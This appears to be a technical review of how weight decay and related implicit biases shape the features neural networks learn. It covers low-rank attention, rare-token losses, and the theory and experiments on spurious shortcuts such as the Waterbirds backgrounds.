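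This changes which cues the network keeps. With the spurious feature at three times the scale and a penalty strength of 0.30, the network with separate factors drops the core feature and gives the spurious one a weight of 0.27. The fully connected network keeps both, with weights of about 0.21 each, which is the ridge solution at λ = 1. Once the correlation disappears, the squared error is 1.64 for the network with separate factors and 1.03 for the fully connected one. Every nonzero solution of the fully connected network is a ridge solution for some λ, however many linear layers it has, so depth alone does not make weight decay drop cues.

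With several outputs, the penalty makes the set of channels between input and output sparse, rather than the set of cues. Any weight matrix splits into channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The strengths of the channels are the matrix's singular values, and its rank is the number of channels with nonzero strength. Across all ways of writing a matrix W as a product of two matrices, the minimum of half the sum of their squared weights is the sum of W's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. An L2 penalty on the two matrices therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the channel strengths of their product.

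Attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different positions in a text, contain such products. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that the L2 penalty and the nuclear-norm penalty have matching local minima for any differentiable loss, if W's rank is limited to what the two factors can produce. They also prove that the gap between the two penalties closes exponentially fast during training, so the pressure toward low rank begins long before training converges. That proof assumes very small gradient steps and weights that stay bounded. They make further simplifying assumptions to show that training with AdamW settles at the same kind of solution.

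Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In this case, the penalty subtracts λ from each singular value above λ and sets the rest to zero. If the singular values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, then λ = 0.5 removes the two smallest and reduces the others to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A single matrix under the same penalty would keep all five, each divided by 1.5. Because the inputs have equal variance, the case cannot show whether the penalty would favor a spurious feature with a large scale.

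Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, give the penalty for L linear layers as L times the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With more than two layers, this penalty produces local minima of different ranks, always including one where every weight is zero, so the solution that training reaches can depend on where it starts.

How the layers connect also affects what becomes sparse. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) reviews results for several linear architectures. When each input has its own chain of weights, as in the version of the two-cue example with separate factors, weight decay favors using few inputs. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, it favors using few spatial frequencies.

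Most networks also have nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. According to *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023), L2 regularization in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights, after each unit's incoming weights are rescaled to length 1. This favors few active units. If recognizing a bird's shape and recognizing water require different hidden units, the penalty acts somewhat like an L1 penalty on the two cues. If one unit can respond to both, the network need not drop either cue.

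Low rank, few active neurons and few cues are therefore different properties. The fully connected network above has a product of rank one, the lowest nonzero rank, yet it uses both cues. A network could also depend only on the background and still spread that information over hundreds of neurons. Rank and neuron counts come from the weights or activations alone, but counting the cues a network relies on requires changing them in the input and observing how the output changes.

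### Measurements of rank

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, explain low rank without assuming that training reaches a minimum. In a fully connected layer, one training example contributes a gradient of rank one, so a batch of B examples changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most B. Weight decay keeps shrinking what earlier batches contributed. After enough steps, the layer is close to a sum of recent updates, and its rank is at most about

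B·log(2/ε)/(2ηλ)

Here ε is the allowed error relative to the size of the layer. The proof requires the layer's norm to stabilize, as it did in the paper's experiments, but assumes nothing about the data.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and an allowed error of ε = 0.1, the limit on the rank is 3.8 million, far above the width of any normal layer. To get a limit below the layer's width, Galanti and colleagues used a width of 10,000 units, batches of six, λ = 0.008 and an allowed error of at least 0.3.

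Their experiments support the claim that weight decay lowers rank. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and counted the singular values larger than 0.1% of each layer's largest. The average count fell when they increased weight decay or the learning rate, or used smaller batches. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. They found the same trends in several other architectures, including a small vision transformer. They describe the effect of low rank on generalization as marginal.

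The formula depends on λ only through its product with the learning rate, which fits the view of D'Angelo and colleagues that decay works by changing the course of training. In their ResNet-18 runs, the outputs also became steadily less sensitive to small changes in the weights as that product rose. Low rank is therefore not evidence that training found the solution with the smallest weights.

The pattern extends to other kinds of network. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, varied weight decay in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. Values ranged from 0 to 0.1 for the classifier and from 0 to 10 for the others. Yunis measured effective rank, which is low when a few singular values account for most of the total. More decay lowered it in all four networks, until too much decay shrank the weights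 toward zero altogether.

Yunis also tested which channels mattered in networks trained with ordinary settings. Deleting the weaker half of the singular values in every matrix except those in the final layer left the loss close to that of the full model. On average, the networks needed little of what those weaker channels carried, but deleting them could still have greatly increased the loss on a few unusual inputs.

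In language models, results for attention layers vary with the setup. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters and measured the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. A decay of 0.1 on the attention weights noticeably reduced this fraction compared with no decay. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that the attention matrices of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model stayed close to full rank at 0.1. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, which determines which positions a token attends to. The value-projection product, which determines what information moves between positions, stayed close to full rank.

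This compression did little harm to the smaller models. Kobayashi and colleagues varied decay separately in the attention layers and in the feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own. With feed-forward decay at 0.1, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with attention decay at 0.1, and 11.70 at 0.25. Feed-forward decay had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay held at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

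They also examined the trained weights of Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In every attention head, the sum of singular values nearly matched half the sum of squared weights, as their theory predicts for a model trained with decay. This suggests that the pressure toward low rank was present, but it does not show how much rank the model lost, because there was no copy of Llama 2 trained at another λ for comparison.

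The strongest evidence against equating low rank with few features comes from *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, which pretrained OLMo-2 and Llama-2-style models with decay values as high as 10. It then trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of movie reviews and the topic of news articles from the models' hidden layers. These classifiers were generally more accurate at every layer in models trained with stronger decay, even though those models had lower-rank attention. The models also learned new tasks better during fine-tuning, but very large decay values damaged them. The best value tested for reasoning tasks was 1.0 with 20 training tokens per parameter and 0.3 with 140.

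Those classifiers measure how well a model's hidden layers encode a feature, which doesn't show whether the model uses it. Sentiment and topic could both become easier to read from the hidden layers while the model uses fewer features to predict the next word. Sentiment and topic are also common properties of text, so the test would probably miss the loss of rare features.

### A model in which features can be counted

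Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a small artificial network in which they could count the represented features. The network compresses 1,000 features into between 10 and 100 numbers, then tries to reconstruct the features from those numbers. Each feature has its own row of weights, and Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if the length of its row exceeds one half.

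A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Here, the network represented most or all of the features this way when decay was weak, or when it was negative and pushed each row of weights toward length 1. Strong decay reduced the number of features to roughly the number of dimensions, leaving only the most frequent ones.

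The loss would be easy to miss in an average. In one of their setups, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common feature appears a tenth as often as the most common one. If a network keeps only the 100 most common of the 1,000 features, it loses 90% of the features but only 31% of all feature occurrences.

Liu and colleagues then examined the output matrices of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. The tokens were in superposition, so the models represented more than just the most frequent ones. However, Liu and colleagues did not train language models at different decay strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that these measurements of the output matrix do not establish how the rest of the network behaves.

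Which features survived in the artificial network depended on how frequent they were, and frequency does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. Suppose 2% of the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Pressure against rare features would remove this spurious feature before the birds' plumage, but it could also remove a core feature that identifies only one uncommon species. This makes it more plausible that weight decay leaves fewer features than that it favors spurious ones.

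### Rare tokens and rare examples

Weight decay is likely to hurt performance on rare cases first, because it shrinks a weight at every step, while a rare example pushes the weight back up only when it appears. If such examples are rare enough, the contribution of one may fade before the next appears.

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) tested this on language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on either 25,000 or 75,000 movie reviews. They compared the usual average loss, which common tokens dominate, with a loss that gives every distinct token equal importance.

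| Weight decay | Average training loss | Loss with every token weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising weight decay (λ) from 0 to 1 increased the average loss by a third and the equally weighted loss by almost 150%. The increase was concentrated in tokens that appeared only a few times as the next token, and loss on the most common tokens largely stayed the same. At the usual setting of 0.1, the equally weighted loss rose by only 6%.

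These losses were measured on the training data. The smaller models passed over the 25,000 reviews about 26 times, and accuracy on individual tokens was close to 99% at every decay strength, so the models had memorized most of the text. The experiment therefore shows that decay makes rare tokens harder to memorize, but not how well the models would predict the same tokens in new reviews. Large models that see most of their data once might also behave differently.

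Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work by Balestriero and colleagues that found a similar pattern in images. Stronger decay made a ResNet-50 perform worse on some ImageNet classes, especially when some classes had fewer examples than others.

Weight decay is not the only cause of poor performance on rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small language model on artificial text with known token probabilities. In these runs, Adam's running average of squared gradients was set to cover only about the last 20 steps. Adam without weight decay underestimated the probability of rare tokens, as did AdamW and a related optimizer, RMSProp. Adam scored −2.72, RMSProp −2.65 and AdamW −2.25, where more negative numbers mean greater underestimation. Someone comparing Adam with plain SGD could therefore mistake an effect of the optimizer for an effect of decay.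 Pinto and colleagues avoided this problem by using AdamW throughout and changing only λ.

Pruning deletes weights from a network, so it is a more extreme test of losing capacity than weight decay. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy changed little, while accuracy on particular classes and unusual images fell much more. Some of those images had wrong or ambiguous labels, so losing accuracy on them was not always harmful. In a follow-up on CelebA, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), they found that pruning raised errors disproportionately for underrepresented groups.

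Yunis found that pruning a network's smallest weights largely preserves its strongest channels, which are also the ones that survive weight decay. But pruning usually deletes small weights abruptly, while decay acts throughout training and gives the remaining weights time to adjust. Hooker and colleagues' pruning results therefore make it more plausible that strong decay harms rare groups, but they don't demonstrate it.

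A rare group can consist of common features. In the bird photographs, only 56 waterbirds appear on land, but waterbirds and land backgrounds are each common, so pressure against rare features would not necessarily remove either one. It might instead prevent the network from memorizing those 56 photographs individually. Yunis found that networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, had much higher-rank weights than networks trained on true labels. If decay blocks memorization, the 56 photographs keep producing large errors during training. Those errors could push the network toward the bird's own features, or they could remain, because 56 examples out of 4,795 add little to the average loss.

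## Whether the spurious solution needs smaller weights

Pressure toward small weights favors a shortcut only if the shortcut fits the training data with smaller weights than the core feature does. Fitting the data includes fitting the exceptions, so a network that depends on the background must find some other way to classify the 56 waterbirds on land, and that takes weights too. Most of the theory on this comparison concerns classification, where the comparison matters even without weight decay.

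### Small weights without a penalty

In the regression examples, unpenalized training had a single best solution, which gave the shortcut no weight. Classification often has no best solution. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the prediction is the sign of w·x, the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), keeps falling as y w·x grows. So if some weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that with more inputs than examples, infinitely many directions of w classify the training set perfectly, and some of them generalize badly.

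Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. This is the direction of the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that satisfy y w·x ≥ 1 on every example. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the starting weights don't affect this direction, and fully connected deep linear networks have the same bias under an exponential loss.

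A weak L2 penalty selects the same direction. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the Waterbirds paper, uses an earlier proof that the penalized solution approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. The preference for small weights therefore remains when weight decay is switched off.

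That preference does not always favor the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a dataset with four distinct points. The core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is +B or −B, whose sign matches the label in a fraction p of the examples. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for any B and any p below 1. Putting weight on that feature would reduce the margin on the examples where its sign doesn't match the label, so the core weight would have to grow to compensate.

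But training reaches this solution very slowly, and a penalty stops it short. With p = 0.95 and B = 1, the two features have the same correlation of 0.9 as in the regression example. Minimizing the average logistic loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights gives:

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 68% |
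| 0.001 | 4.57 | 1.22 | 27% |
| 0.000001 | 10.63 | 1.35 | 13% |

As λ falls, the spurious weight levels off just below 1.5. Its relative size shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, and weight decay prevents that growth. In this example, a stronger penalty therefore increases relative reliance on the spurious feature. When the core and spurious features have equal scales, the classifier still gets every example right. If the spurious feature has three times the scale of the core feature, any λ above about 0.033 makes the classifier get every exception wrong.

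Stopping training early has a similar effect. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, when the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. The decline is slower when the shortcut is more reliable. The first gradient steps increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. By the time the core feature could correct this, the loss and its gradients are tiny.

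They checked this with networks trained on digit images and CIFAR-10. They made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. Then they duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicating examples cannot change a maximum-margin solution, but the networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut.

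### The cost of memorizing exceptions

Real photographs also contain details that appear in only one picture, such as an oddly shaped branch. A network can use these details to memorize an exception without learning anything about birds. Sagawa and colleagues built a linear model of this memorization with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, each example's noise is nearly unrelated to the others', so the model can correct one example with little effect on the rest.

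In a small version of the problem with 100 training examples, the spurious feature matches the label in 95 and has the wrong sign in 5. The core feature is noisier, as if some birds were blurred, and has the wrong sign in 20. Each example's own details have a squared length of S = 4, so using them to change the model's output on that example by m adds m²/4 to the sum of squared weights.

A weight of 1 on the spurious feature adds 1 to the sum of squared weights and gives 95 examples an output of 1 on the correct side. The 5 exceptions start at −1 and each need a correction of 2, which adds 2²/4 = 1 per example and brings the total to 6. Using the core feature in the same way adds 1 for its weight and 20 for its noisy cases, a total of 21, so the spurious solution fits the training data with much smaller weights.

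The best solution mixes the two features. The last two columns of the table give its weights, assuming that the core feature's errors are unrelated to the shortcut's.

| Exceptions to the shortcut | Cost with shortcut alone | Cost with core feature alone | Core weight in best mixture | Spurious weight in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
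| 20 | 21 | 21 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 31 | 21 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The model in every row fits the training set perfectly. But memorized details do not help with new examples, so the first two models get every new exception wrong, while the last gets 80% right. The order reverses at 20 exceptions, where the shortcut fails as often as the core feature.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a general version. The squared norm of a solution grows with the number of minority examples if it uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features, a model trained on a loss that gives every group equal total weight can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

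The theorem assumes that the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut and has the wrong sign in at least 16% of examples. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. The proof also requires at least 100 minority examples, making up at most 1 in 2,001 of the total (about 0.05%), so the training set must have at least 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, the minority is about 5%.

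Their experiments show the same pattern under milder conditions. With the reweighted loss on CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted every training example had errors above 60%. With the ordinary loss, worst-group error was above 50% at every width.

Reweighting stops working in wide networks because a maximum-margin solution must satisfy y w·x ≥ 1 on every example, regardless of the example's weight in the loss. Removing majority examples changes the solution because it leaves fewer examples with noisy core features to memorize. A wide network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

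Sagawa and colleagues made reweighting effective again by raising the L2 penalty λ until wide models no longer fitted every training example. Worst-group error then improved under the reweighted loss but stayed about the same or got worse under the ordinary loss. The four-point example suggests why. Under a strong penalty, each weight is roughly proportional to its feature's covariance with the label, as in ridge regression. The shortcut's covariance is large in the original data but zero when the data are reweighted to equal groups. The same weight decay can therefore suppress the shortcut under the reweighted loss and favor it under the ordinary loss.

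### When the core feature is perfect

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so noise in the core feature may not be the main reason for failure. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for other causes in tasks where the core features fully predict the label. In one task, a linear classifier separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using a large set of random nonlinear features of each image, plus one spurious number representing a background color.

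The core features predict the label for every example in this task, but some examples are harder to fit than others. Fitting more digits with a margin of at least 1 took larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using color for the majority and digit features only for the minority, which has fewer examples and is easier to fit.

Let r be the norm of the smallest core-only weights that fit the minority, divided by the norm of those that fit everything. With a spurious feature of ±1, their theorem bounds the weight on it, w_sp:

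1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

The spurious weight is at least 0.37 when r = 0.1 and at most 0.11 when r = 0.9. The lower bound gives no information once r exceeds one quarter. A spurious weight of 1 is enough to cause errors, because reversing the color then moves an example's output from 1 on the correct side to 1 on the wrong side.

The argument depends on the required weights growing with the size of the training set. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on digits and on CIFAR-10 but did not explain it, though they suspect it happens because larger samples contain more unusual examples. The theorem also assumes that, within each class, the shortcut is unrelated to the core features.

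Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, made the core feature easier still by using a single input equal to the label. The shortcut matches the label in 90% of training examples but has B times the scale of the core feature, and the remaining inputs are random noise. With B = 10, 300 inputs and 1,000 examples, a linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

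They proved that the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut a larger contribution than the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are many noise inputs per exception, and B is large enough. Unlike the result of Sagawa and colleagues, this one allows fewer weights than training examples. However, the constants in the proof require well over 10,000 noise inputs per exception. The experiment supports the same conclusion with about three, a range the proof does not cover.

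The 100-example model shows why a perfect core feature can still lose. Let f be the part of an example's output that comes from the core and spurious features. The example's own details must supply the remaining 1 − yf, at a cost of (1 − yf)²/S. The smallest-weight solution therefore minimizes

w_x² + w_y² + Σ(1 − yf)²/S

where the sum runs over the n training examples. Because y is +1 or −1, (1 − yf)² equals the squared error (y − f)². Multiplying everything by S/n gives the average squared error plus S/n times the sum of squared weights. This is ridge regression with λ = S/n, although nobody added a penalty. (The equivalence requires that no example's f overshoots its label, which is true in the cases here.)

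The earlier regression results then apply here. With a perfect core feature and 5 exceptions to the shortcut, S = 10 gives the same weights as λ = 0.1 did in the two-cue example. If the shortcut has three times the scale, its contribution exceeds the core feature's when S is above about 24. If the examples have no details of their own, S is zero and only the core feature gets weight.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem with the same contrast. Its data also have a core feature, a larger spurious feature and noise specific to each example. The theorem covers a linear model trained with weight decay that shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. The model classifies new examples by the core feature when the noise is absent, but when it is present, the model still fits the training set and classifies new examples by the spurious feature.

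One of their conditions, that the number of noise inputs be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples, appears too weak. A linear model with 50 noise inputs cannot memorize 1,000 exceptions independently, so the result probably also requires enough noise inputs to fit the exceptions. Their measurements on Waterbirds are consistent with the general account. They estimated how much a network's prediction on each training photograph depended on having trained on that photograph, and the estimates were higher for the minority groups.

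### What weight decay adds

None of these theorems compares different strengths of weight decay. Their penalty is either absent or close to zero. The 100-example model can show what a larger one would do, at least with a squared loss. An explicit penalty λ then adds to the one that comes from memorization:

total penalty = λ + S/n

Bombari and Mondelli's formula for wide random features models has the same form. Weight decay strengthens an existing bias. It makes the most difference when examples have few details to memorize, and little when S/n is already large.

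Puli and colleagues tested this directly by training their linear classifier with AdamW on 1,000 examples with 800 inputs each, at several strengths of weight decay. A weight decay of 0.00000001 raised test accuracy to about 50%, better than with no decay, though the model still relied on the shortcut. Smaller values changed little, and larger values made accuracy worse than with no decay. They attribute the harm to the shortcut's larger scale.

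The calculation above does not explain why the smallest effective weight decay value reduced the loss on test exceptions. That small amount of decay may have limited how far the model fitted the exceptions' noise. The result also comes from a single artificial dataset whose shortcut has ten times the scale of the core feature, and a penalty should do the most harm in that case.

### Shortcuts that networks learn first

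Some recent theory explains shortcuts without a weight penalty, by the order in which a network learns features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR), which no linear model can compute. The third number matches the label except in a minority fraction q of the examples. They train both layers of a ReLU network with plain SGD, using new examples at every step and no weight decay.

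They prove that the network learns the third number, the shortcut, first and exponentially fast. The network can learn both features, but the initial gradient is much stronger for the shortcut. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they produce almost no gradient, and learning of XOR nearly stops. After as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong.

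The proof requires q to shrink toward zero as d grows. For a fixed q, the paper's simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later, while some of its units keep the shortcut. An analysis of a simplified version with one hidden unit gives the time the core feature takes to overtake the shortcut. If the core weight starts at 0.01, that time is about 22 times as long for q = 0.001 as for q = 0.05.

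Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had found similar behavior with a wider range of artificial features. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature, but with unlimited new data the networks eventually learned it perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. The shortcut could still be read from the hidden layer, and the final layer's weights on it stayed largely stable.

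Since these networks see new examples at every step, they cannot lower the loss by memorizing exceptions. Weight decay plays no part in the XOR theorem, but it could add a second reason to prefer the shortcut. In such a network, an L2 penalty effectively penalizes the size of each hidden unit's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weights. This total is 2.83 for the standard four-unit solution to XOR and 2 for copying the third number. A strong penalty could therefore favor the shortcut if q is small, but a weak one would favor XOR in the long run, because only XOR fits the minority.

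*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between examples that describes how very wide networks train. The kernel's eigenfunctions are independent patterns in the data, and networks learn those with larger eigenvalues sooner. The paper shows that in a linear network, patterns shared by large clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. If most waterbirds appear on water, those images form a large cluster, and the network learns their shared pattern early.

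Patterns that cover more of the data also keep more influence after training. Suppose the cluster centers lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. Under a squared loss, the final weight on a cluster's direction is then π/(π + σ²), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With shares of 90% and 10% and a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. The variance plays the same role here as the penalty λ in ridge regression, so scattered data can shrink the weaker direction even without weight decay.

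Lim and colleagues also argue that margin maximization cannot be the only cause of shortcuts. A very strong penalty on output size stops margins from growing, but it leads to the same decision boundary as a squared loss, and that boundary can still depend on the shortcut. Their ResNet-18 experiments all used a weight decay of 0.0001, so they do not show whether decay changed the result.

### The condition that decides the direction

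In the 100-example model, whether the shortcut or the core feature gives the cheaper solution depends on their correlations with the label, r_s and r_c, the shortcut's scale s relative to the core feature's, and the total penalty λ + S/n, written Λ below. The shortcut alone is cheaper than the core feature alone when

r_s²/(1 + Λ/s²) > r_c²/(1 + Λ)

When Λ is close to zero, the feature with the higher correlation gives the lower regularized loss. When Λ is very large, scale matters as much as correlation, and the shortcut gives the lower regularized loss if s·r_s exceeds r_c. Raising weight decay therefore favors the feature with the larger scale, as in the regression examples. At equal scales, it does not change which single feature gives the lower regularized loss, but it can change how the best mixture divides the weight.

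A deep network has no fixed feature scales to put into this formula, so we instead compare the smallest weights that let it fit the training data mainly through the core feature with the smallest that let it do so mainly through the shortcut. Each solution's weights include those needed to fit the training examples that its main feature gets wrong. Weight decay should favor the solution with smaller weights. One recent theory of shortcut learning holds that the shortcut solution has larger weights, in which case weight decay should push the network away from the shortcut.

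## Experiments with a planted shortcut

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how strong a shortcut is relative to the core features, or how many other shortcuts there are. Researchers avoid this problem by planting their own shortcut, such as a colored border around every picture. They choose its size and how often it matches the label, and at test time they can remove or reverse it without changing anything else. This lets them test whether weight decay pushes a network toward the shortcut, as most of the theory above suggests, or away from it.

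### A theory that weight decay removes shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that networks often learn a shortcut first and that weight decay later moves them to the core features. They assume that both kinds of solution can fit the training data perfectly, but that the shortcut solution has larger weights. Write V_sc for the squared norm of the shortcut solution and V_st for that of the "structured" solution, which uses the core features. Once the network fits the data, the loss gradient vanishes and only decay changes the weights. Each step then shrinks the squared norm by a fraction of about 2ηλ, so the time needed to get from V_sc down to V_st is proportional to

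log(V_sc/V_st)/(ηλ)

At η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a tenfold drop takes about 11,500 steps. Truong and Truong predict that the network keeps the shortcut under weak decay because the switch takes too long, switches under medium decay, and learns little under very strong decay.

The formula gives the time the weights take to shrink, but the network may not switch cues as they shrink. The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so its gradient can balance the decay while the network still uses the shortcut.

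Truong and Truong also contradict themselves about which solution has the larger weight norm. Their formal definition assigns the larger norm to the shortcut, because a shortcut concentrates the prediction in a few directions. But when they explain why networks find the shortcut first, they say it has the smaller norm, and they repeat this in a discussion of language models. If the shortcut had the smaller norm, the logarithm would be negative, and so would the predicted time.

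They cite norm ratios between 3 and 37 as confirmation of the first order. But the 37-fold ratio in their CelebA results compares a run at λ = 0.001 with one at λ = 1, and stronger decay would shrink the weights whichever cue the networks used.

The theory has better support in modular arithmetic, where a network first memorizes a table of answers and finds the general rule much later. Truong and Truong report that all six of their predictions hold there. Memorizing the table plausibly takes larger weights than computing the rule, since the table has many more entries than the rule has parts. But a memorized table is not a spurious cue, so the result may not carry over to shortcuts.

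### The theory's own weight-decay sweeps

For their main test of shortcuts, Truong and Truong put a colored border around each CIFAR-10 picture. Each of the ten classes had its own color, and 95% of the training pictures had a border in their class's color. They measured accuracy on pictures without borders, called clean accuracy. They also ran sweeps on Waterbirds and CelebA, measuring worst-group accuracy. They trained all the networks with AdamW.

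| Task and network | Weak decay | Medium decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordered CIFAR-10, small network | 58–69% (λ = 0.001–0.01) | 55–58% (0.05–0.3) | 26–44% (0.5–1.0) |
| Bordered CIFAR-10, ResNet18 without normalization | 60.0% (0.01) | 69.8% (0.1) | 49.5% (1.0) |
| Bordered CIFAR-10, ResNet18 with batch normalization | 73.9% (0.01) | 78.1% (0.1) | 74.7% (1.0) |
| CelebA, small network | 89.1% (0.001) | 88.0% (0.1) | 87.0% (1.0) |

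In the small network, the weakest decay gave the highest clean accuracy, although in theory the network should keep the shortcut at that setting. A caption in the paper instead puts the peak at medium decay, at about 58%, compared with 69% in the text. Accuracy under strong decay may have been low partly because those networks had learned less overall.

The ResNet18 results fit the theory better, since clean accuracy peaked at medium decay both with and without batch normalization. However, each figure comes from a single run, and four repeated runs of the small network varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 4.2-point gain with batch normalization is also about what weight decay added in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, which had no planted shortcut. The theory is also hard to apply to a batch-normalized network, because the same solution can have almost any norm.

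A fourth variant of the network used group normalization, which rescales values within each picture instead of across the batch. The squared norm of its weights fell by 67% from its peak, almost exactly as much as with batch normalization, yet its clean accuracy was only 50.5%. Truong and Truong conclude that shrinking weights are necessary for the switch but not sufficient.

They also varied the reliability of the border in the small network, holding λ at 0.1. Clean accuracy was 78.2% when the border color was right half the time, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2%, about chance, when it was always right. With a perfect border, both cues fit the training labels, so weight decay should have favored the pictured objects, at least eventually, if the border solution had the larger weights. After 200 passes through the data, the network still relied on the border.

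On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at every λ from 0.0001 to 1, with no consistent trend. For comparison, Sagawa and colleagues' classifier reached 60.0% with ordinary training. The small network had probably learned too little about birds for weight decay to make a visible difference.

The CelebA task was to recognize smiling, with blond hair as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly as weight decay increased, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 1.8 to 3.2 points. Each setting had only two runs, so these changes may be noise. Truong and Truong count the steady decline as a confirmed prediction, although under their three-outcome account the best result should occur at medium decay.

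They attribute the failures on these two datasets to a lack of what they call clean norm separation, a condition that holds when the size of the weights reliably indicates which solution the network is using. They introduced this condition after seeing that the delay formula did not fit the CIFAR-10 runs, so a fair test of it would need new datasets.

### Networks that return to the shortcut

In Truong and Truong's account, networks move in one direction, from the shortcut to the core features. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found many networks that moved back to the shortcut. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer is odd or even, which gave the right answer in 90% of training examples. They then tested the networks on examples where the shortcut was always wrong.

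Among two-layer networks trained with AdamW, 23 of 30 got every such example right at some point in training when the weight decay was 0.1, and 21 of 30 did when it was 0.4. But 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's accuracy, and only 6 kept the true rule. The stronger decay therefore seems to do little harm if researchers score each run by its best result, but not if they test only the final networks.

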